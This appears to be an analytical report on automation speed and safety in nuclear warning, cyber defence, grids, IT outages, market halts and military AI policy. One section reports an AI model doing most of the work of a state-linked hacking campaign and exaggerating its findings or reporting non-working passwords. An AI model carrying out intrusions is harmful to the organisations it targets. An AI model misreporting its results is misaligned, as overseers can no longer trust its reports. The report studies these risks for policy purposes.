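How close the alarm came to causing a launch is less certain. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (Podvig, 2003) gives good reasons to doubt this. The Soviet Union never made launch on warning its main plan, and its generals expected enough of their weapons to survive a small attack. They also expected hours or days of rising tension before any nuclear war. Tension was already high, however, because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean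 airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Petrov's report probably mattered, but even if he had trusted the alarm, several people above him would have had to make the same mistake before a launch.

### Did the safeguards work?

The political scientist Scott Sagan examined the American alarms in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and sided with Perrow's theory of normal accidents. He argued that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the real problem was the design of the system and the organisation that ran it. The same false alarm could have been far more dangerous if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

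On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American radar station reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Sagan traced the report to a coincidence in which a satellite appeared over the horizon while the station's operators were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba. Officers learned that the report was false when the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion.

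Events before and after the 1979 alarm also support him. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for tests but did not get the money. After the alarm, the government spent $16 million on a separate test site, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. The new site dealt with stray test data, but an unrelated part failed seven months after the first alarm.

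Brown and the two senators came to the opposite conclusion. Brown wrote that in 1979 "the systems worked as designed", because people used independent data to override a computer's mistake. Hart and Goldwater said that the June alarms had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war. Starting a bomber's engines is a precaution against its being destroyed on the ground, and many more people would have had to act before it attacked anyone.

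The armed forces also learned more than Sagan's criticism suggests. NORAD launched fighters in November 1979 but not in June 1980. After the June alarms, SAC's duty officers had instructions, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. According to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commanders not to move forces in response to computer-generated warnings until someone had confirmed the threat.

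GAO, Congress's auditor, was less reassured, and testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Precautions can also alarm the other side. In 1980 journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and raise their own, which would be a slower, human version of the flash-war problem. An unnamed defence official could say only that he hoped the Soviet system was as secure as the American one.

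The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about alarms that have not happened. Early-warning systems have operated since about 1960 without causing a nuclear launch. By the rule of thumb for rare errors, 66 years without an accident show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the annual risk is below 3/66, or about 4.5 percent. At 4.5 percent a year, the chance of an accident within 15 years would be about 50 percent. The true risk may be hundreds of times lower, but the record cannot prove it.

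Most of that record also comes from times when nobody expected an attack. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America, or about 100 a year. If the chance of a real attack in a calm year were one in 1,000, each alarm would have about a one in 100,000 chance of being real. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack to one in 50 for one week, and the usual two alarms occurred that week, each would have about a one in 100 chance of being real, a thousand times higher. Officers would have the same information and the same number of minutes to check it, but they would be much less ready to dismiss the alarm.

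### What AI could change

AI could probably have prevented the 1983 alarm. Image-recognition software is well suited to telling a rocket's exhaust from sunlight on a cloud, and engineers can train it on many real launches and false signals. Software could also compare satellite and radar data faster than people can. If it cut the evaluation in the earlier table from six minutes to two, the president would have 16 minutes instead of 12 for a land-based attack. For the submarine missile, the process would still take two minutes too long.

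Deciding whether a group of launches is an attack is a harder problem. Nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train software on simulated ones, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out. The 1979 alarm was itself a simulated attack, so software trained on similar simulations might have been more likely than the officers were to classify it as real.

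AI could also weaken the check that showed the American alarms were false. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may become correlated when important institutions rely on the same models. Suppose satellites produce 100 false alarms a year, and radars independently confirm one in every 10,000 of them by mistake. Both would be wrong together about once a century. If one model interpreted both sets of data and made the same mistake with both for one alarm in 1,000, this would happen about once a decade. Officers might not notice that agreement between the two systems had become less reliable, because their screens would still show matching results.

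Other uses of AI could make leaders want to decide sooner, because better surveillance might help an enemy find their missile submarines and mobile launchers. A government that no longer expects those weapons to survive an attack has more reason to launch on warning, and could lose more time for checking that way than faster analysis would save. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that confidence in the weapons' survival matters most, because governments with that confidence have less reason to take risks with AI.

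The same article gives reasons to expect restraint. Armed forces want systems that work, they test them heavily, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. Even so, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation if an attack killed its leaders, though accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. Perimeter may even have reduced the pressure to hurry, because a leader unsure about an alarm could wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. The danger was that the system might wrongly register an attack and his death.

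### A human decision without time to check

A person can have the final say over a nuclear launch and still have no way to tell whether the warning is true. If Petrov's superiors had had only ten minutes to decide, they would have had to do so before radar could confirm or contradict the satellites. Podvig's 2002 article similarly argues that launch on warning leaves so little time that officers' procedures have to be almost automatic, and that officers may have no time to recognise an error, let alone correct it.

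AI could reduce the time spent checking a nuclear warning even if people still make the decisions. A president who receives one clear summary instead of several conflicting reports might approve a response faster. Conflicting reports are unpleasant in an emergency, but in June 1980 they helped officers recognise that a warning of attack was false.

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was useful coming from two rivals, but it was not a treaty and had no means of verification. It also covered only the decision, not the warning on which a leader would base it. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had gone further by promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decisions as well as carrying them out.

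As of December 2026, no publicly known treaty has made the 2024 commitment binding. The Stockholm institute's 2026 yearbook suggests that AI in nuclear command is still limited to support work, so governments do not appear to have handed launch decisions to software. Neither the Lima statement nor the 2022 review sets a minimum time for checking an alarm, so a president could follow both and still order a launch before radar could show that a satellite warning was false.

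## Cyber operations and critical infrastructure

Disconnecting a computer is much easier to undo than launching a missile, so many organisations let software disconnect computers without human approval. Staff review the disconnection afterwards and reconnect the computer if the software was wrong.

### Why defenders automate

An intruder who breaks into one computer usually wants to reach others, because the first rarely holds anything valuable. Security companies call the time this takes "breakout time". CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software, put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. An analyst who needs ten minutes to examine an alert could stop a typical intruder but not the fastest.

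In some attacks, one group breaks in and another takes over to steal data or demand a ransom. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between break-in and handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Much of the drop occurred because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. The second group may still wait before doing any damage, but defenders can no longer count on having hours to respond before the handover.

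Automatic defences can respond quickly only to attacks they detect, and many intruders prefer to stay hidden. Kutscher, who runs the consulting arm of Google's security firm Mandiant, found that the median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 a year earlier, and that the median for espionage was 122 days. One type of malicious software survived in network equipment for nearly 400 days. Organisations commonly keep their logs for only 90 days, so investigators could no longer see how the intruders had got in.

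Microsoft reports that at QNET, a direct-selling company, its Defender software disconnected an infected computer from the network 128 seconds after first detecting the attack. Choosing a response took 102 of those seconds. No employee had to act, and the attack did not spread. The same response would have been too slow to stop an intruder who moved to another computer within 27 seconds.

Microsoft says it keeps the precision of its automatic isolation decisions at 99 percent, which means that 99 of every 100 computers it isolates should really be under attack. In 10,000 isolations, about 100 would be mistakes. Spread across 100 companies, these mistakes would leave each company without one computer for a while, but patients could be in danger if they all happened in one hospital on the same morning. Microsoft makes the hospital case less likely by limiting automatic isolation to workstations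 and releasing them after a set time.

### When the defence is wrong

An administrator writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security site, described a defence that cut off traffic from two networks of industrial control equipment when alerts suggested that attackers had taken over the equipment. Staff took an hour or two of hectic consultation to establish that this was a false alarm. The supposed attack could only have come from a make of control equipment that the organisation did not use.

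In May 2026 Microsoft Defender mistook part of Datto RMM, a program for managing computers remotely, for malicious software and quarantined it. *Datto RMM* (2026), the incident log of the program's maker, Kaseya, shows that Microsoft corrected the detection rule within about six and a half hours of the first notice. The correction did not restore the quarantined files, and Microsoft had no automated way to restore them, so technicians had to repair the computers by hand, without the tool they would normally have used to reach them remotely. Three weeks earlier, another update had made Defender flag legitimate certificates that Windows uses to recognise trustworthy websites and software, according to *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026).

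Software failures can harm people who don't use the software. In April 2010, an update from the security company McAfee misidentified a normal Windows file as a virus, causing computers around the world to restart repeatedly. Fox News (2015) reports that about a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed elective surgery and turned away emergency patients without traumatic injuries.

According to longform.social, the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, has warned that attackers could also trigger badly configured automatic defences to disable administrators' accounts, delaying the response to an attack.

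Whether automatic isolation is worth the risk depends heavily on what the computer does. Suppose that isolating a healthy office laptop costs $100 in lost work, while leaving an infected one connected costs $50,000. Isolation then makes sense if the chance of infection is more than about one in 500. If the computer controls a water pump and isolating it by mistake would also cost $50,000, the chance of infection has to be above one in two.

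### Striking back across a border

Isolating a computer mostly affects its owner. A "hack-back" goes further by breaking into the computers that an attack seems to come from and disabling them. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, thought that most cyber defences only protected their own networks, but that states could program them to counterattack. To do so lawfully, the software would have to make three judgements:

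1. Is the incoming operation an armed attack, a lesser use of force or some other unlawful act?
2. Does the law allow force in self-defence, or only a milder countermeasure?
3. Is the planned response necessary and proportionate?

Software is better at detecting attacks than at making these judgements. Attack traffic often has recognisable patterns, but proportionality depends on the overall harm to the other state and on what the defence is meant to achieve. Governments have recognised relatively few armed attacks since 1945, so there are few examples to learn from. States also disagree about what the legal terms mean. *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* (O'Meara, 2025) points out that the limits on cyber self-defence remain unclear, which leaves states more freedom to use force.

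The software may also strike the wrong country, since attackers often work through computers they have taken over elsewhere. Deeks and colleagues describe a case in which an attacker deliberately works through a third state's critical infrastructure. The victim's automatic response damages that infrastructure, and the third state retaliates against the victim. In 2014, Edward Snowden told *Wired* that the US National Security Agency was developing a system called MonsterMind that could strike back automatically. He feared that someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and that the United States would hit a Russian hospital in response.

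Working out who is responsible for a cyberattack can take far longer than launching a counterattack. On 24 February 2022, an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network. The attack also cut the remote link to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Western governments publicly blamed Russia on 10 May, almost 11 weeks later. Their intelligence agencies may have known much sooner, but they are unlikely to have known within the seconds an automatic counterattack would take.

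Deeks and colleagues warn that if two states both used such software, they could be in an armed conflict before either knew it. This would be a flash war without the delay of missiles and drones travelling to their targets. Governments have seldom treated a cyberattack as grounds for military force, but the people who showed that restraint had time to consider their response.

Existing rules do little to limit this kind of automation. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber capabilities. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, an Australian Army paper, notes that Australia is investing in autonomous cyber capabilities that use AI. In *Delegating war initiation to machines* (2024), Deeks asks whether a national leader may lawfully let a machine decide to use force. United Nations norms mainly cover what states intend and do, but private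 companies run much of the infrastructure. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) points out that if a power company's software blocks traffic that a grid across the border needs, no government has made a decision.

### Intrusions run by AI

An ordinary script can spread through a network in seconds, so attackers do not need AI to be fast. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI. AI has had less effect on the speed of intrusions than on how much of an intrusion can run without a person.

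In September 2025 Anthropic found that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude to break into computers. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. At peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, intervening perhaps four to six times per campaign, according to a shorter account by Anthropic. Their involvement took little time in two examples from the full account.

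| Task | Time Claude worked | Time people spent |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and using it | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting data | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

An operator who spends ten minutes on every four hours of AI work could in theory supervise 24 intrusions at once. In practice, Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Those errors slowed the attackers, but newer models may make fewer of them.

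Anthropic took ten days to work out the full extent of the campaign, but it banned accounts as it found them. Banning them early was sensible, since ten days is long enough for 60 four-hour stretches of AI work against each target.

By 2026 this way of working had spread to criminals and individuals. In most of the cyber operations described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One intruder used a single stolen token (a digital key to an account) to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work of taking tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

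Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they do not show how fast a typical attack is. But its separate analysis of 832 banned accounts also found that attacks were becoming more autonomous.

### The 2003 blackout

Power grids depend on automatic protection because electrical faults spread too fast for people to stop. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) accept full automation for balancing supply and demand within milliseconds, if engineers build in limits and a fallback. They want a person to approve slower steps with serious consequences, such as restoring service after a failure.

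Relays have disconnected faulty power lines without human approval for about a century, so Yazdinejad and colleagues overstate the change when they argue that cyber defences for the grid will break the assumption that a person makes each important decision. Software that chooses among several responses according to the situation would be new, and that choice makes its behaviour harder to predict. They acknowledge that most systems in use still follow fixed rules, and their main example is a hypothetical attack on a substation.

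The blackout of 14 August 2003 shows how conventional automation can fail. It began in the part of Ohio run by the power company FirstEnergy. The alarm program in the company's control room stopped working without warning, so the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. A joint American and Canadian task force later reconstructed the events.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 p.m. | The alarm program stops working |
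| 3:05 | A major power line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 3:32 and 3:41 | Two more major lines disconnect |
| 3:42 | Control-room staff realise that their computers are not updating |
| 4:06 | A fourth major line disconnects and the failure starts to spread beyond Ohio |
| 4:13 | The cascade is largely over, and about 50 million people have lost power |

The operators did not know that anything was wrong for most of the almost two hours between the alarm failure and the cascade. Other companies phoned to ask about problems on the lines, but the operators trusted their screens. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the failed servers but did not check with the operators whether the alarms worked.

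The staff had 24 minutes to act once they realised there was a problem. The task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have prevented the blackout. This cut would have been roughly 2 percent of the demand that eventually lost power. But it is hard to decide to black out part of a city before knowing which lines have failed.

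The fourth line had no short circuit, but its relay responded to heavy current and low voltage as if there were one, and disconnected a line that the grid badly needed. Relays elsewhere then did the same. In those seven minutes the grid was tightly coupled, and no operator could have kept up. The relays also protected power stations and transformers from damage, which is one reason most customers had electricity again within a day or two.

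Engineers needed weeks to find the fault in the alarm program, which was conventional software with no AI. The fault appeared only when two processes tried to change the same data at almost exactly the same moment. FirstEnergy had also failed to trim the trees under its lines, and if it had trimmed them, the alarm failure might have passed unnoticed. Better organisation could therefore have prevented the blackout, but the alarm failure turned a local problem into a regional one.

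### The CrowdStrike update, July 2024

Security companies send out frequent updates because attackers keep changing their methods. At 4:09 a.m. UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers. Its software expected 21 pieces of data but received only 20. When it tried to read the missing one, the computer crashed. CrowdStrike uses AI to detect attacks, but AI did not cause this fault.

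CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. Airlines, hospitals and banks around the world had to stop or slow their work.

CrowdStrike corrected the mistake in little over an hour, but repairing the computers took much longer, because many of them crashed each time they started and could not download the correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to find its recovery key. CrowdStrike said on 25 July that more than 97 percent of the affected systems were working again. If Microsoft's estimate of the number affected was right, up to 255,000 computers were still out of action six days after the mistake. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights.

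Many customers had delayed new versions of CrowdStrike's main program so that others would find any faults first. That did not protect them, because CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to everyone at once. It had a good reason to hurry, since customers are exposed until they receive a new rule. But a short delay for most customers would have let CrowdStrike see the first computers crash before it updated the rest.

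### The AWS outage, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, two copies of one of its own programs interfered with each other and brought down a database service in northern Virginia that many other services rely on. AWS attributed the failure to the timing of the two copies, and its explanation did not involve AI.

The programs kept the service's entry in the internet's address system up to date. AWS ran three copies independently, so that the others could continue if one failed. That night one copy was unusually slow:

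1. The slow copy checked that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, then got held up.
2. A second copy installed a newer list and started deleting old ones.
3. The slow copy, relying on its outdated check, replaced the newer list with its old one.
4. The second copy deleted that old list, which left the service with no addresses at all.

Each copy followed its instructions. AWS had added the extra copies for reliability, so the accident supports Perrow's argument that safety devices can create new ways to fail. But the design was also flawed, and a second check just before step 3 might have prevented the accident. Perrow's theory therefore does not mean that nobody could have done better.

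The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the address problem within about 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m. But another system, which manages the computers AWS rents out, had fallen too far behind to catch up. Launches of new virtual computers did not return to normal until 1:50 p.m., 14 hours after the failure began.

Meanwhile, automatic health checks were making matters worse. They tested new computers before the network was ready for them, took those that failed out of service, and put them back when a later test succeeded. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removals, and the working computers returned to service. AWS also switched off the address programs worldwide until it could correct the fault.

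## Safeguards: adding time, limits and simplicity

AWS engineers turned off the automatic removals during the 2025 outage, giving up one protection because it was doing more harm than good. Most safeguards involve a similar tradeoff, and their drawbacks depend largely on which part of the problem they change.

| What the safeguard changes | Examples | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| How fast the process acts | Automatic halts, pauses after a set number of actions | A real attack may get through during the pause |
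| How long people take to notice and correct a failure | Expiry dates for data, independent checks, drills | Staff time and some missed threats |
| How much harm is possible before correction | Limits on duration, area and number of engagements, staged updates | Missed targets and slower repairs |
| How strongly systems affect one another | Separate networks, caps on automatic responses | Less help from neighbouring systems |

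### Limits on time, area and number

States have put time limits on automated weapons for more than a century. Under a Hague convention of 1907, an unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lose control of it. Under a 1996 protocol, at least 90 percent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

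Such limits are easy to state and test, but the devices that enforce them can fail. Israel's M85 bomblets had a self-destruct mechanism and a claimed failure rate of about 1 percent. Specialists who examined strike sites in Lebanon after the 2006 war put the real rate at about 10 percent.

Limiting the area a weapon searches reduces the risk of mistaken attacks because the weapon can only attack what it comes across. If one civilian radar in every 500 square kilometres resembles an enemy radar, a munition that searches 100 square kilometres will come across 0.2 of them on average, and one that searches ten square kilometres will come across 0.02. But the enemy radar may have left the smaller area by the time the munition arrives.

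Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the same difficulty with a swarm of drones. A brigade sends the swarm against a particular formation of tanks that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. At 30 kilometres an hour, each tank could be anywhere within ten kilometres of where the scout saw it, an area of about 314 square kilometres. The swarm may attack tanks that nobody selected if it searches the whole area, but it may find nothing if it stays near the original position.

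The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires a weapon to finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further input from an operator. If jamming blocks contact with the operator, the weapon has to stop. A commander who expects jamming will be tempted to set very wide limits at the start, which would satisfy the rule but defeat much of its purpose.

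A limit on the number of engagements gives the firmest guarantee. The faulty battery in the earlier example made four wrong engagements in two minutes. If it had needed new approval after every two, it would have stopped at two, however long the diagnosis took. The limit does no harm when there are few threats, but if ten real missiles arrive together, the ship could be lost because the crew has to keep renewing its approval.

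### What stock markets have learned about halts

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts an automated process when it crosses a set limit. Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since the late 1980s and so offer far more evidence about them than any military system does, but the results are mixed.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the main American share index fell 7 percent on four days, and each time the exchanges stopped trading for 15 minutes. The fall did not reach the next limit, 13 percent, on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. But its members had helped to design or run the system they were judging, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without the halts.

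China had the opposite experience. On 4 January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after 7 percent. Prices reached both limits that afternoon. Three days later they reached both again, hitting the second only a minute or two after trading resumed from the first halt. Regulators suspended the scheme that night, after four trading days.

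The Chinese regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell as prices approach a limit because they fear being unable to sell later, and their selling pushes prices to the limit. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam had described this possibility in 1994. Hui Chen and colleagues (2024) built a model in which a circuit breaker lowers prices and makes them more volatile near the limit, which increases the chance of reaching it. China's two limits were unusually close together, which gave traders a strong reason to hurry after the first halt. But the yuan was falling and a ban on selling by large shareholders was about to end, so the market might have fallen steeply anyway.

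Studies of single stocks suggest that the effect of a price limit depends largely on what happens when it is reached. On the Taiwan exchange, where a share could not move more than 7 percent in a day, David Cho and colleagues (2003) found that prices accelerated as they neared the upper limit, with weaker evidence for the lower one. David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found no sign of this magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit started a five-minute auction instead of shutting traders out. Traders have less reason to rush to sell if they know they will still be able to sell later.

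Halting one part of a system can also cause problems in others. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. With so many shares paused, traders could not easily value the funds that held them, and some fund prices fell far below the value of their holdings.

### How an enemy could use a halt

Automatic pauses like stock-market circuit breakers carry an added risk in war, because an enemy could trigger them to gain a military advantage. An enemy who learns that a missile battery pauses for 60 seconds after ten engagements could send ten decoys first. At $30,000 each, the decoys would cost $300,000. An attacking missile flying at 300 metres per second would then cover 18 kilometres during the pause, more than half the distance at which the ship in the earlier example could first detect it.

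A military magnet effect is possible too. If a treaty paused both sides' weapons once fighting reached a certain level, a commander close to that level might fire everything before the pause began. Secret thresholds would make this harder, but both sides have to know a treaty's threshold.

The Spanish auctions suggest that it is better to change how an air defence weapon operates than to switch it off. After ten engagements, the battery could keep firing at objects moving at missile speed but require approval before firing at anything slower. Neighbouring batteries could also pause at different times. Neither measure would have helped the Tornado's crew if the software had still labelled their aircraft a missile.

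A force loses much less by halting an offensive process than a defensive one. If a headquarters pauses strikes on a list of fixed targets for an hour because three in a row have produced unexpected damage reports, the enemy gains little beyond the extra hour.

An armed force also needs its own way to stop an automated system. Trump's memorandum on military AI tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system that American forces depend on. This protects those forces from a supplier switching off a missile defence during a war, but it also means that a supplier who discovers a dangerous fault may be unable to stop the software without the government's approval.

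### Expiry dates for target data

Putting an expiry date on each entry in a target database would shorten the time that a mistake goes unnoticed. After that date, the software would not propose the target until somebody had checked it against new evidence.

If one building in a hundred changes its use each year, about 68 of 1,000 entries that nobody has checked for seven years will be wrong. If analysts check every entry once a year, about five will be wrong on an average day. At an hour per check, a yearly review of 10,000 targets takes 10,000 hours, or the work of about six full-time analysts. The real figures are unknown, but unless these guesses are far off, a large armed force can manage the work in peacetime. Catching up on overdue checks in the first week of a war will be much harder.

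Entries on a target list need very different expiry dates, depending on the target. An entry for a bridge might safely last a year, one for a barracks three months, and one for a parked missile launcher ten minutes. A bridge's use is unlikely to change, but the traffic on it can change within seconds, and an expiry date does not protect against that.

The main objection to warnings is that hurried staff will click past them, as officials reportedly did before the strike at Minab. Hospitals have the same problem with software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of these warnings and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of them.

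A block that is hard to override works better, but it can delay necessary action. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested one on orders for two drugs that are dangerous together. Clinicians who encountered the block dropped the order 57 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed needed treatment for four patients. A targeting system could likewise allow an override if a named officer gives a reason and the software records it. Commanders would then at least know how often their staff used old data.

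### Checks that fail separately

A second check is most useful when it does not share inputs with the first, but even checks built separately may fail on the same cases. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version was very reliable on its own, but in a million tests there were 1,255 cases where more than one version failed, far more than if the failures had been independent. Some cases were hard, and different programmers got them wrong in different ways.

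Checking a result against a different kind of evidence is safer than running another copy of the analysis. Analysts can check a photograph of a building against public listings, or a radar track against an aircraft's transponder signal or flight plan.

Requiring two checks to agree also means missing more real threats. Suppose each of two independent detectors recognises 95 percent of enemy missiles and mistakes 2 percent of friendly aircraft for missiles. If the battery fires only when both agree, it will wrongly target 0.04 percent of friendly aircraft instead of 2 percent, but it will engage only about 90 percent of the missiles. This tradeoff is worthwhile when missiles are rare and many friendly jets are flying, but it may not be during a heavy attack.

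### Staged updates and looser connections

If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty 2024 update to 1 percent of computers first, and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company introduced staged releases afterwards. Customers who are still waiting for an update lack its protection, so the first stage should last only about as long as a serious fault usually takes to appear.

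A short trial can miss faults that take time to appear. The error in the Patriot's clock became dangerous after about 20 hours of continuous running, so an hour's trial on a few batteries would not have revealed it. A staged release also means running two versions at once for a while. The trouble at Knight Capital began this way, with new software on seven servers and old code on the eighth. Designers have to make sure that both versions interpret every message in the same way.

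Looser connections limit how far a failure travels. In the 2003 blackout, Ontario lost power but most of Quebec did not, largely because Quebec links its grid to its neighbours through converters that do not pass on sudden disturbances. The converters are expensive, and ordinary lines can sometimes support a neighbouring grid more quickly in an emergency. In air defence, the equivalent might be a rule that a track from one battery, which could be mistaken, can warn other batteries but can't make them fire. But a battery whose own radar is blocked by a hill would lose the benefit of its neighbour's view.

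Removing unused functions has fewer drawbacks. Knight Capital stopped using its Power Peg trading function nine years before the leftover code ruined the firm. Deleting old code can also cause faults, but engineers can choose when to test the deletion.

### Drills that measure correction time

Armed forces could measure how long a crew takes to stop a failing system, just as they count flyable aircraft and loaded missiles. Trainers would inject a fault without warning, such as a false track or a failed identification receiver, and record how long the crew took to notice it and to stop firing. A commander could then use the slowest times in the formula for harm and compare the result with the number of friendly aircraft nearby.

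The result should affect what a unit is allowed to do. A ship like the *Gettysburg*, whose IFF had failed eleven times a day, might need a second confirmation before firing at aircraft near its own carrier until technicians had repaired the IFF. Captains would have a reason to hide such failures if reporting them always led to restrictions, so the inspectors should not be their subordinates.

The Pentagon's capacity for independent testing has been shrinking. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the staff of its main operational testing office by about half. In October 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed* (Eisner, 2026) reported that congressional auditors had found AI weapons and projects that did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. Trump's memorandum does order standard methods for testing national-security AI,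 with drafts due by early October.

### Dividing the work

How people and machines share a task may matter more than whether a person gives final approval. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, for example, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) had AI sort the X-rays of about 40,000 women by risk. One radiologist read most of the X-rays, and two read those with the highest risk. In a similar group of women, two radiologists read every X-ray. The radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent less reading and found slightly more cancers.

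As in cancer screening, a targeting staff could use software to decide how many people review each case, sending a building next to a playground to three analysts and a remote radar mast to one. The comparison is limited because an enemy can disguise a target to fool a particular program, which a cancer does not do. Armed forces also often never learn who was in a building, whereas doctors eventually learn which women had cancer.

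Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when they had to give their own answer before seeing the suggestion, or had to wait for it. Participants disliked these designs most, and officers under pressure would probably dislike them too. A reviewer who has 29 seconds per target also has no time to form an opinion first.

Another approach is to let machines act quickly only when the action is the safer choice. Since 2014 American F-16s have carried software that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. Its makers credit it with saving more than ten pilots. The software can act quickly because avoiding the ground is almost always right. A missile could turn away automatically if its camera recognised a bus, while a person would still have to choose the target. In missile defence there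 may be no safer choice, because holding fire can be as dangerous as firing.

### The Pentagon's directive

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that the directive's stated purpose was to reduce both the probability and the consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements.

The directive's senior review has had little visible effect. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that qualified, or officials had waived the review. The deputy secretary can waive most of its requirements "in cases of urgent military need". A later law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of such waivers within 30 days and state the reason, the weapon involved and how long the waiver will last,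 according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

Policy can limit a weapon's autonomy even when its design does not. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out an entire mission autonomously but which operators have used with a person deciding each attack. Such a limit is easy to impose, but a new order may be enough to remove it.

Trump's memorandum required an updated directive by 3 September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest public one. Other American policy has moved towards fewer restrictions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Pentagon policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. It also describes how the department pressured Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against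 using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

An update to the directive could keep the present structure and still address speed. Before senior officials approved a weapon, the programme would have to state its expected correction time and how many wrong engagements could happen within it. The directive calls for "appropriate" levels of human judgement, which are hard to determine without such figures.

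### The Political Declaration and the Geneva talks

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by late 2024. They agreed, among other things, to test their systems, train the people who use them and keep the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The declaration isn't binding and doesn't provide for inspections. China and Russia have not joined, so it does least to limit the most dangerous interactions between opposing systems. It can still help allies agree on tests before they connect their air defences.

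Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed binding rules in Geneva for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. An expert group spent three years drafting possible elements of an agreement and adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the treaty campaigner Magnus Løvold (2026) calls that report heavily watered down.

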